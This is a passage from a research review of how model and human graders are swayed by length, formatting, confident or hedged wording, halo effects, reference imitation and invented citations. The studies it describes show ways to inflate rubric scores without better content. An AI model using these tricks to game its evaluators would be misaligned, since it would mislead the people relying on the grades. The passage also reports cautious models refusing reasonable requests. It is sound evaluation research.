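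Length may not be the only cause of the change, however. A software error had cut off the short Turkish answers after a few words, and a different model wrote the longer ones. Ballı also always showed the two versions in the same order. When two answers are identical in substance, a grader may always choose the one in a particular position, which could produce a figure like Gemini's 0% without any preference about bullets. The experiment still shows that strong reactions to trivial formatting did not end with the models Soumik tested in 2025.

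### Prompts that try to correct the grader

Soumik compared nine ways of prompting graders or combining their verdicts, including the plain prompt behind the results above. With the most successful, a combined prompt, the grader reasons step by step and scores the responses on five general criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning). It judges the two responses twice, in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if its verdicts conflict.

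The table sets the change in agreement with human preferences, on 400 pairs of chatbot answers, beside the change in bias towards longer answers.

| Grader | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement, combined prompt | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
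| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The gains in agreement for Claude and Gemini Flash are large and remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Llama's gain does not, and the small changes for the other two could be due to chance. But the length score shifted towards longer answers in four of the five graders, including the three whose agreement improved most. This may be because a grader that has to assess completeness and depth finds more to credit in a longer answer. Better agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee less bias towards length, and a developer who checks only agreement could miss the shift.

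Step-by-step reasoning on its own reduced the preference for Markdown the most, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, but most of the preference remained. Under the combined prompt, Gemini Pro's score barely changed, at +0.74, and Claude's rose slightly to +0.73. Soumik recommends making the formatting of answers uniform before grading, or telling the grader to ignore it.

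Scoring the five general criteria without the other measures changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. On a harder set of 200 pairs, in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, the criteria lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the same set from 74% to 87%. These criteria were much vaguer than those in a benchmark such as ResearchRubrics, so the results provide little evidence about detailed rubrics. They do suggest that asking a grader to score "clarity" and "completeness" will not by itself stop it from responding to surface features.

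### Graders with a rubric

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving graders a rubric or a reference answer creates new weaknesses. They edited texts to appeal to that guidance without changing the texts' meaning.

In their broader experiment, the researchers had six models score the better and worse answers in 1,056 pairs. On the unedited pairs, using a rubric changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.3 percentage points, with a modest improvement for most models. After the researchers edited the worse answers to appeal to the rubric, the models were 0.1 to 2.2 points less accurate with the rubric than without it.

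A second experiment looked for specific weaknesses in graders. The most important for rubric scores is what Li and colleagues call criteria entanglement, known in psychology as a halo effect. A grader that should assess each criterion separately tends to give similar scores to all of them, even when the text is clearly weaker on some. Edits that exploited this raised creative writing scores by at least half a point in 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the grader, compared with 4% to 19% for unedited texts. In role-play dialogues, the figures were 9% to 28%, compared with 4% to 15%. The researchers attribute the smaller effect in role-play to a stricter method, in which graders assess each dimension independently and deduct points for particular faults.

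A halo effect could make formatting matter far more than a rubric's weights suggest. In the example rubric for the bus report, a table is worth one of the 15 points. If a tidy table also makes the grader more generous about the winter range or the comparison with other towns, it could affect most of the total score. This effect is probably less likely with yes-or-no questions about specific facts than with the broad numerical scores in the creative-writing test, but Li and colleagues didn't compare the two directly.

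They also found that graders overlook qualities that the rubric doesn't mention, which they call a criteria loophole. Edits that exploited this raised scores in 15% to 29% of creative-writing cases. Texts that imitated the structure and phrasing of a reference answer also swayed graders who had been given that answer. In mathematics, graders who had previously located an error missed it in 27% to 55% of cases when the text imitated the reference answer, compared with 8% to 27% when it didn't. In benchmarks that score a report against a reference report, a similar layout might therefore earn credit even if the rubric gives no points for layout.

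The researchers also gave graders role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. Graders that had to check all the dimensions at once never found more than about 15, however many there were. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the graders then reported one or two faults even in texts that had none. As the earlier calculation showed, subtracting points for each false claim can offset the advantage of a longer report, but only if the grader keeps finding false claims as they accumulate. If the number it finds levels off, a longer report loses no more points for its additional false claims.

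*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether a grader's verdict depends on the criterion at all. It used 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from Gemma and LLaMA, and reversed the meaning of a criterion while leaving the response unchanged. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so for only 16.8% of the Gemma responses and 32.2% of the LLaMA responses.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. A response that never mentions emergency care fails both a criterion that asks it to recommend emergency care and one that asks it to advise against emergency care. But such cases would have to be very common to explain failure rates of 68% and 83%. If a grader's verdicts often stay the same whatever the criterion asks, they must depend on something else in the text, and length and formatting are obvious candidates. The experiment didn't vary either, so it can't show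 how much they contribute.

### Documents as long as a report

Long documents are harder to grade, and there is less evidence about them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which compares model graders' verdicts with expert judgments. Its texts average about 9,250 tokens and include 840 deep research reports, as well as scientific surveys, medical reviews, creative writing and long chains of reasoning.

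On 200 Chinese research reports, giving graders a rubric raised the share of pairs they put in the same order as the experts from 55% to 71%. On 640 newer reports in Chinese and English, the share rose only from 42% to 48%. (It can be below 50% because a tie counts as wrong when the experts had a preference.) The newer reports keep their original tables, figures and layout, and the experts scored them on logical structure, presentation and freedom from bias, so formatting was part of what graders had to judge. Graders agreed with experts less on these reports than on any other kind of text in the benchmark.

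For scientific surveys, using a rubric raised graders' average accuracy in ranking by structure from 55% to 62% but lowered their average accuracy in ranking by content from 58% to 49%. Content accuracy fell in all eight grader setups, which cover seven models, one of them in two modes. The test included only 41 survey topics, and the figures don't explain the drop. Still, a rubric can evidently make a grader better at judging structure but worse at judging content.

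Chen and colleagues also checked whether accuracy depends on length. Without a rubric, four strong graders tended to become less accurate from the shortest quarter of texts to the longest in three of the six datasets, including the newer research reports. The other three datasets showed no such trend. A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show a preference for length, because a grader could make more mistakes on long reports and still underrate them as often as it overrates them.

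Two cases come closest to direct evidence of overrating. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it was general software instructions and only a few sentences addressed the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max, a Chinese language model, gave it 9.26 out of 10, compared with a human score of 5.87. In the other, a report of about 14,000 tokens described a different technology from the one the user had asked about, and the same grader gave it 8.85, compared with a human score of 5.37.

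Chen and colleagues take the catalyst case as evidence that graders can mistake broad coverage for a real answer. That is plausible, but a gap of more than three points doesn't prove it, because Qwen3-Max may simply give higher marks than people do. A short report that missed the point might then have received a similar score. A controlled test would cut the general material, keep the few relevant sentences and grade the report again.

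### Features that still need a test

A brief literature search found no experiment that separately changes the headings, tables, number of bullets or bold text in a report and grades each version with a rubric. Soumik lists tables, code blocks and the density of Markdown among the features that *Judging the Judges* did not measure, even for short answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effect of lists separately, but not in reports. The search also found no experiment that padded reports. Soumik padded short answers, and human graders in a separate trial assessed padded peer reviews.

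Some rubric designers already try to avoid rewarding formatting alone. *PReMISE* (2026), for example, adds a warning to a criterion about good structure so that bullets and headings earn nothing if they add no content. Without tests of individual features, it is hard to know which ones most need such a warning.

Bold text would be the easiest to test, because removing it changes no words. A researcher could remove the bold from the council's bus report, grade both versions several times with the same rubric, and compare the verdicts on each criterion. The repetition matters because graders sometimes change their verdict on an identical text. Headings would be nearly as easy to test, if the paragraphs still made sense without them.

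Experiments that remove tables are harder to interpret. Turning the table of bus prices into sentences makes the report longer and less useful, so a lower score could be partly deserved. The criterion that asks for a table should change from yes to no. The other six criteria in the example rubric concern facts, errors and relevance, which don't depend on layout. If the grader stops giving credit for the winter range when only the price table has changed, the grader has made an error.

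## Confident and hedged wording

Model graders usually give lower scores to hedged text, but they seldom score strongly confident text above plain text. The evidence comes from one-sentence answers, job interviews and whole research papers. Human raters can overlook errors in assertive text, at least when checking the facts takes effort.

### Hedges in short answers

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, ran an early controlled test. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, and had GPT-4o make two new versions of each, one with a hedge and one with a strengthener (a phrase that signals confidence, such as "certainly"). They used the 20 hedges and 20 strengtheners most common in language models' writing, each in proportion to how often models use it. The most common hedge was "I'm not sure", and the most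 common strengthener was "I am confident". The researchers checked the new versions by hand and corrected about 2% of them.

Five model graders saw a question, a reference answer and one version of the answer being graded, and decided whether that version was correct. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each grader accepted.

| Grader | Plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
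|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Every grader, including GPT-4 Turbo, accepted plain answers most often and hedged answers least often. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and favored hedged answers, but they swapped its figures for correct and incorrect answers, as their breakdown by dataset shows. The table uses the corrected figures.

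Strengtheners didn't make the graders more likely to accept wrong answers either. Llama 3 8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when the wording was plain, 61.6% when it contained a strengthener and 87.2% when it contained a hedge. GPT-4o showed the same order, with much smaller differences. The graders were therefore not simply rewarding confidence. They may have penalized any comment on certainty because such comments are unusual in short factual answers.

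Lee and colleagues also measured how often a verdict switched in either direction. On the correct answers in the table, hedges switched 47.4% of Llama 3 8B's verdicts, 19.8% of GPT-4o's, 8.8% of GPT-3.5's and 4.2% for each of the other two. The two Llama models fit the researchers' conclusion that more capable graders are more robust, but GPT-4o was less robust than the older, weaker GPT-3.5.

Grader ability made a more consistent difference in a pairwise test, in which graders chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 823 instructions. Hedging only the correct answer cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 77.0% to 46.8%, but GPT-4o's only from 93.3% to 88.3%. When the wrong answer also expressed certainty, all five graders did slightly better than with the hedge alone, so sounding certain made the wrong answer slightly less persuasive.

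Some of the penalty for hedging might be fair. About a fifth of the hedges were "seems unlikely", "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a grader could reasonably take as a refusal to commit. But human graders were about as accurate on hedged answers as on the others. Nine people each judged 100 answers, with three people assigned to each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for answers with strengtheners and 87.0% for answers with hedges.

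Pairwise grading can greatly magnify a small penalty for hedging. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but only 22.8% when hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers alone. The same grader had changed few of its verdicts because of hedges when it judged answers one at a time with a reference.

The pointwise results are closer to rubric grading. In the example rubric for the council's bus report, giving an electric bus's winter range earns 4 points. If GPT-4o scored a hedged fact in a report the way it scored these answers, hedging the range would lower the score by about 0.8 of a point on average. This estimate is rough because a hedge in a one-sentence answer applies to the whole answer, but in a report it applies to one claim among hundreds.

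### Newer graders

Tone alone rarely misleads recent models when they can recognize the right answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs. Each model chose between a right answer reworded to sound hesitant and a wrong one reworded to sound assertive. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The paper doesn't report results for unedited answers, so tone may not have caused some of the mistakes.

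False authority reduced accuracy much more than a confident tone did. When the wrong answer came with invented citations and scholarly jargon, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss and 51.0% for Gemma. This matters more for research reports, which are full of citations that a grader may not open.

Hedging has a larger effect when there is no single right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of answers to 100 job interview questions, with the same content but with hedges such as "I think" and "sort of" in only one version. Seven models scored the answers on a five-point rubric, and all seven scored the hedged version lower on average. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the others 3.28, so the hedged scores were about 20% lower. The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the same gap as a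 share of the lower score.

Interviews are unusual because an employer may reasonably treat hesitation as information about the candidate. A candidate who "thinks" a method would work may have less experience with it than one who says it does. A council reading a bus report wants to learn about the buses, not how self-assured the writer is.

### Hedging throughout a document

The test that comes closest to using full reports uses research papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a cautious one, with instructions to keep the claims, numbers, citations and approximate length. Six models then reviewed each version separately, scoring it from 1 to 10 overall and from 1 to 4 for soundness, significance,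 evidence and clarity.

The researchers also produced versions in the style of native and non-native English writers. The non-native version is a useful baseline because it went through the same kind of rewriting but had as many hedges as the original, about 1.5 per 1,000 words. The table shows the average overall scores.

| Grader | Original | Non-native rewrite | Confident rewrite | Hedged rewrite |
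|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, confident papers scored almost the same as the non-native rewrites, while hedged papers scored lower with every grader. Nearly all of the gap between confident and hedged papers therefore looks like a penalty for hedging, although the researchers conclude that graders reward confident rhetoric.

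Follow-up tests with GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini had similar results. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered scores from all three graders. Removing the added strengtheners made a significant difference only for Claude, which gave higher scores to the version with them. Adding strengtheners to the hedged papers lowered scores from all three, much as strengtheners had lowered acceptance of short answers in EMBER, Lee and colleagues' test.

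A fall of 0.1 to 0.8 points out of ten is modest, but it can change whether a paper near the cutoff passes. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude's scores would have passed 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Gemma and Qwen gave such high scores that hedging almost never changed the decision.

The scores for separate criteria are more worrying for rubric grading. All six models gave the confidently worded papers higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the research was the same. Only three also rated them clearer. A general rubric question about evidence therefore doesn't prevent wording from affecting the score.

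The hedged papers were extreme, however, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. Even the milder follow-up, which added hedges to the confident papers, used 7.0 per 1,000. Some of the hedges were also inappropriate. In one sample passage, the rewriting model added "appears to occur" to a statement about which grader showed the largest effect, although the same sentence gave the exact percentages. A careful reviewer could fairly lower a paper's score for hedging a result that its own figures establish.

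No equivalent experiment appears to exist for deep research reports graded against a task-specific rubric. A criterion that requires a particular fact leaves less room for tone to affect the grade than an overall score does, so the effect may be smaller. The results for GPT-4o on short answers suggest that it wouldn't always disappear.

### Telling graders to ignore style

Telling a grader to ignore style doesn't reliably stop style from affecting scores. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good student answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the answers on a 1 to 10 rubric, with instructions not to penalize any of these features.

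Both models still marked down every kind of altered essay. Informal language lowered scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. Non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90 points, and grammatical errors by 0.60 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a significant penalty, of 0.40 points. A grader can check that *x* = 4 however the student phrases it, but judging an argument, whether in an essay or a research report, leaves more room for the writing to influence the score.

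Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the instruction failed. The penalty remained, but they never graded the same answers without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the penalty. They also didn't vary hedging. The penalty for non-native phrasing may not carry over to newer graders and more polished writing, since Macharla Vasu and colleagues found almost no effect of non-native style on overall scores. However, their non-native papers were fluent and grammatical, while the student answers had phrases such as "2x is becoming 8".

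Warnings specifically about tone have had mixed results. When Yin and colleagues told graders to beware of assertive phrasing, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.0% for gpt-oss and from 92.8% to 96.4% for Gemma, but stayed at 99.0% for Claude. Results were similar when a grader reviewed its own first verdict for signs of bias.

Lee and colleagues tried two prompts with Llama 3 70B. The table shows how many percentage points the grader's accuracy fell when a correct answer contained a hedge.

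| Prompt | One answer at a time, with a reference | Choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| Warning that such phrases may deceive | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

Reasoning step by step halved the loss in pairwise grading but more than quadrupled it in pointwise grading, so a developer who grades with a rubric can't assume that a remedy that works in pairwise tests will work there too. Step-by-step reasoning may help a grader compare the content of two answers, but it may also give a grader with only one answer more opportunity to argue that "I'm not sure" isn't an answer.

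### Human raters

People are also less likely to notice errors in confident text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some responses cautious and uncertain, and others authoritative and persuasive. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, rated overall quality from 1 to 5 and rated assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

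| Style of response | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive responses had the fewest errors, but the researchers found they had the most. These figures exclude responses that refused the request. The researchers' subset had only about 60 responses in each style, so the differences between its error rates are uncertain. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

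The instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also correlated (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction is unclear, since good responses may strike people as more assertive.

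*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies to support the view that hedged language lowers readers' trust and confident language raises it, even for wrong answers.

The people in EMBER, by contrast, graded hedged and confident answers almost equally well. They had a reference answer beside them, while Hosking's crowdworkers had to look up facts themselves and earned 60 pence for each pair of responses they checked. Tone probably matters more when checking takes more work. If so, human graders should be fairly reliable when the criterion includes the fact to look for, such as the correct price of an electric bus. The risk of error is higher when they must judge whether a long report contains any false claims, because they may check only the claims that sound doubtful.

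### When hedging deserves a lower score

Hedged responses sometimes don't answer the question. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious, the share of responses that refused a reasonable request rose from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about the subject and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A grader should give that response fewer points. The controlled edits keep the answer in place, so they can't show how much of the penalty for hedging in ordinary use is deserved.

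A model's hedges may also be a poor guide to how sure the model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked the model the same question several more times and counted the new answers that contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase the model used.

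The same phrase indicated different levels of confidence in different kinds of task. Models ranked phrases by confidence fairly consistently across tasks, but for most models this was largely because they were more confident when they didn't hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

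A grader shouldn't ignore hedges completely, because "the batteries will last 15 years" and "the batteries may last 15 years" are different claims, and the evidence may support only one of them.

### Criteria that match wording to evidence

A good criterion for wording is based on whether a claim's strength matches its support. For example, Sharma and colleagues deduct points for sweeping, uncited statements in their social media task. An illustrative first draft of the criterion penalized a report that "just says things are bad for people's feelings without any proof". The final version names specific mental health effects, such as increased anxiety and disrupted sleep, so graders can apply it more easily.

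A report can avoid this deduction by citing evidence or making a narrower claim, without adding "may". But the criterion only requires a citation to be present, whether or not the source supports the statement. Invented citations easily misled the graders that Yin and colleagues tested, so it would be sensible to check the sources separately.

Med Evidence Bench, a medical benchmark, has criteria that distinguish findings "suggestive of" a condition from those "diagnostic of" it. The criteria can therefore penalize a report for calling a suggestive finding diagnostic, which overstates the evidence, or for the reverse, which understates it.

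The bus rubric could do the same. Its current criterion gives 2 points if the report states that forecasts of battery life are uncertain. Suppose published forecasts range from 10 to 15 years. The table applies that criterion and a more specific one to three invented sentences.

| Sentence in the report | "States that forecasts of battery life are uncertain" | "Gives the range of forecasts without treating one figure as settled" |
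|---|---|---|
| The batteries will last 15 years. | No | No |
| Battery life may vary and is hard to predict. | Yes | No |
| Forecasts of battery life range from 10 to 15 years. | Unclear | Yes |

The current criterion rewards the vague second sentence and might reject the third, which is the most useful to the council. The specific criterion rejects the second and rewards the third, which contains no hedging phrase.

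Such criteria take more work to write, because the rubric writer has to know what the evidence supports. They also depend on a grader that notices small differences in wording. In the HealthBench experiment described earlier, even reversing a criterion's meaning usually didn't change the grader's verdict. A grader that misses a reversal would probably also miss the difference between "suggestive" and "diagnostic". Developers should therefore test these criteria on pairs of sentences that differ only in the strength of the claim.

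## Human graders and padded text

Human experts also give higher marks to padded text. In a randomized trial, researchers nearly tripled the length of peer reviews with repetition and filler, and experts rated the longer versions about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. This matters for model graders too, because developers usually check them against human ratings.

People don't always favor longer texts, however. In one experiment, trainee teachers gave longer essays lower marks than shorter ones with the same expert score.

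### A randomized trial of padding

In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) describe a trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They tested how reliably people judge the quality of the reviews that researchers write of each other's submitted papers. These reviews are much shorter than research reports, but like reports they have no single correct version, and the evaluators scored them on several criteria.

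The researchers selected ten papers, picked one review of each at random and wrote a longer version by hand. They turned section headings into opening sentences, repeated the summary in later sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out in prose the ratings the reviewer had already given by ticking boxes. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

The 458 evaluators had all reviewed other papers for the conference or overseen their reviews. Each received one of the ten papers with either the original review or the padded one, at random, and nobody told them that the trial concerned length. They rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that it showed an understanding of the paper, covered all the required aspects, supported its judgments and gave constructive feedback.

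No evaluator saw both versions, so Goldberg and colleagues compared scores from different people. For each paper, they paired every score for the padded review with every score for the original and calculated

τ = (pairs in which the padded version scores higher + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

If padding had no effect, τ would be 0.5. Suppose two evaluators gave an original review 3 and 4, and two others gave the padded version 4 and 5. The padded version would score higher in three of the four pairs and tie in the other. Counting the tie as half, τ would be 3.5/4, or 0.875. In the trial, each version of a review had about 23 evaluators, giving more than 500 pairs per paper.

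| Rating | Scale | Rise in average score | Rise as a share of the scale's range | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 9% | 0.64 |
| Coverage | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 21% | 0.71 |
| Constructiveness | −2 to 2 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.60 |
| Substantiation | −2 to 2 | 0.31 | 8% | 0.59 |
| Understanding | −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.57 |

All five increases are statistically significant. The average overall score rose from 3.73 to 4.29. Padding raised the more senior evaluators' scores by 0.39 points and ordinary reviewers' scores by 0.58, but there were too few senior evaluators to tell whether padding affected them less.

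Padding had a large effect compared with the differences between ordinary reviews. Goldberg and colleagues used their other evaluations from the conference to estimate how much the reviews' underlying quality varied, and their estimate implies a standard deviation of 0.76 points. Padding therefore raised scores by about three-quarters as much as a one-standard-deviation improvement in quality would.

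The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and their ratings had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully. The trial used only ten reviews, and its margins of error allow for chance differences between evaluators but not between reviews. All ten originals were short, and padding a report that already runs to several thousand words may raise its score less, or even lower it.

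### Why coverage rose most

The padding covered nothing new, yet the coverage score rose more than twice as much as the score for any other criterion. The wording of the evaluation form probably explains much of this. To judge coverage, evaluators had to consider whether the review "adequately comments on" the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution, strengths and weaknesses. An earlier version of *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reproduces the form and two of the padded reviews.

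One of the original reviews mentioned soundness, presentation and contribution only in its tick-box ratings, which rated all three "good". The padded version kept those ratings and added a sentence repeating them. In the other example, the original discussed strengths and weaknesses in a single sentence, and the padded version split it into two, one introduced as a strength and the other as a weakness. An evaluator working through the form could now find a passage for each item.

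Part of the increase may be deserved, because labels help a reader find things. But the reader also has to read almost 500 extra words, and a sentence saying that a paper's soundness is good doesn't adequately assess it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that model graders make the same kind of mistake.

The form also had no criterion for repetition or concision, so evaluators who disliked the padding had no obvious place to deduct points. It lists "a short and dismissive review" as an example of work that deserves the lowest overall score, which may have encouraged evaluators to see shortness as a fault.

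More specific criteria would probably reduce the effect. Graders judge "Covers all the required aspects" by impression, but the example rubric for the council's bus report requires the range of an electric bus in winter. A grader looking for that figure would notice if a report repeated the heading "Winter range" without giving it. The trial is therefore a better guide to broad criteria, such as whether a report is comprehensive, than to criteria that require particular facts.

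### Length and ratings at a working conference

The trial shows that padding can raise ratings, but not how closely ratings follow length in ordinary use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. The main experiment randomly varied whether a paper's reviewers could use language models for limited purposes, such as polishing their writing. Where they could, reviews were about 7% longer, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, rated them slightly higher.

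To see whether length explained the higher ratings, the researchers regressed each paper's average rating on the average length of its reviews. They first standardized the ratings, so that one unit equals one standard deviation of a chair's own ratings. An extra 1,000 characters, or roughly 150 words, was associated with a rating 0.20 units higher (95% interval 0.19 to 0.21). Adjusting for length halved the difference between the two policies, from 0.08 to 0.04.

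Given how much lengths and ratings varied, this result implies a correlation of about 0.35 between them. That is higher than the 0.17 to 0.28 for deep research reports in ResearchRubrics, but averaging several reviews per paper removes some of the random variation that would otherwise weaken the correlation.

The regression covers thousands of papers and reviews of natural length, while the padding trial used ten reviews altered by the researchers. The regression therefore supports a link between length and ratings outside an experiment. Like the benchmark correlations, it can't show how much of the link is bias. Kim and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and make no causal claim.

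They also compared reviews of papers that had both reviewers randomly allowed to use language models and reviewers randomly forbidden to. The reviewers with permission wrote 199 more characters on average, but the chairs rated their reviews no higher. This result is compatible with an effect of 0.20 units per 1,000 characters, since 199 characters would then add only 0.04. The margin of error was about 0.10 in either direction, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of that size.

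### When longer reviews are better

Longer reviews may sometimes deserve their higher ratings. Maddi and Miotti (2024), in *On The Peer Review Reports*, compared review length with later citations for 57,482 published papers, using one review per paper. From 947 words upward, longer reviews were significantly associated with more citations. The researchers argue that reviewers who write more usually request more changes, and that those changes improve the paper.

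The association between a review's length and the reviewed paper's citations is modest. An earlier version of the study, *On the peer review reports* (2023), controlled for the journal's impact factor, discipline, year, funding and similar factors. It found that longer reviews were associated with significantly more citations in eight of nine statistical models. In one type of model, doubling a review's length was associated with about 3% more citations among reviews of 200 to 3,000 words, and about 7% more among those of 500 words or more. There was no association below 200 words.

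Citations measure attention as well as quality, and an ambitious paper might attract both long reviews and many citations even if the reviews didn't improve it. Reviewers also chose which of their reviews to record on the website that supplied the data, and journals had accepted all the papers reviewed. The study is therefore weak evidence that long reviews cause better papers, but it makes it plausible that long reviews tend to be more useful.

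This is compatible with the padding trial. If long reviews are usually more thorough, an evaluator with little time can reasonably treat length as a sign of care, and padding works by adding length without the care. The padded reviews contained no additional requests for changes, the feature that Maddi and Miotti think makes long reviews valuable. They also averaged 755 words, below the length at which the association with citations became significant.

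Length is a weaker sign of care in text from a language model than in text from a person. Someone who writes 500 more words about a paper has usually spent more time on it, but a model can produce them in seconds.

### What essay marking adds

Education researchers have long disagreed about whether longer essays deserve their higher marks. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and human marks. Those are much higher than any of the correlations for research reports. But students often write essays under a time limit, so length partly reflects how fluently they write.

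Fleckenstein and colleagues analyzed 2,389 English essays by German and Swiss students, who had 30 minutes and wrote 311 words on average. The students' English proficiency and background accounted for 38% of the variation in trained raters' scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. Some of that increase may reflect writing skill that the proficiency measures (grades, reading and listening tests, and self-assessments) missed.

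In a separate experiment, 84 trainee teachers each marked nine essays from the same project. The researchers had selected short, medium and long essays with equal expert scores, so length should have made no difference if the trainees applied the experts' standard. The table shows the trainees' average marks, on the experts' scale of 0 to 5.

| Expert score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
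|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees gave longer essays lower marks, especially when the essays were weak. They may have undervalued length, or the experts may have overrated long essays. In the second case, a long essay with an expert score of 2 would be worse than a short one with the same score, and the trainees would have been right to mark it down. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners are less biased than trained raters, but they can't rule it out from their data.

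If human graders score long reports too generously, tests that use their scores as the standard will also give misleading results for model graders. A model grader that ignores length will look biased against long reports.

Training graders may not solve this. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than beginners' did. They also cite a study of primary school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with marks for content but only 0.09 with marks for spelling and grammar. This resembles the NeurIPS result, in that length had the most influence on the criterion about how much a text contained.

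Human graders also show the halo effect that Li and colleagues found in model graders. In another study that Fleckenstein and colleagues describe, trainee teachers gave lower marks to essays with spelling, grammar and punctuation errors, even though they were explicitly told to mark only the content. The same effect may explain why the padded peer reviews gained points for substantiation and constructiveness, although the padding added no evidence or advice.

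### How far experts disagree about research reports

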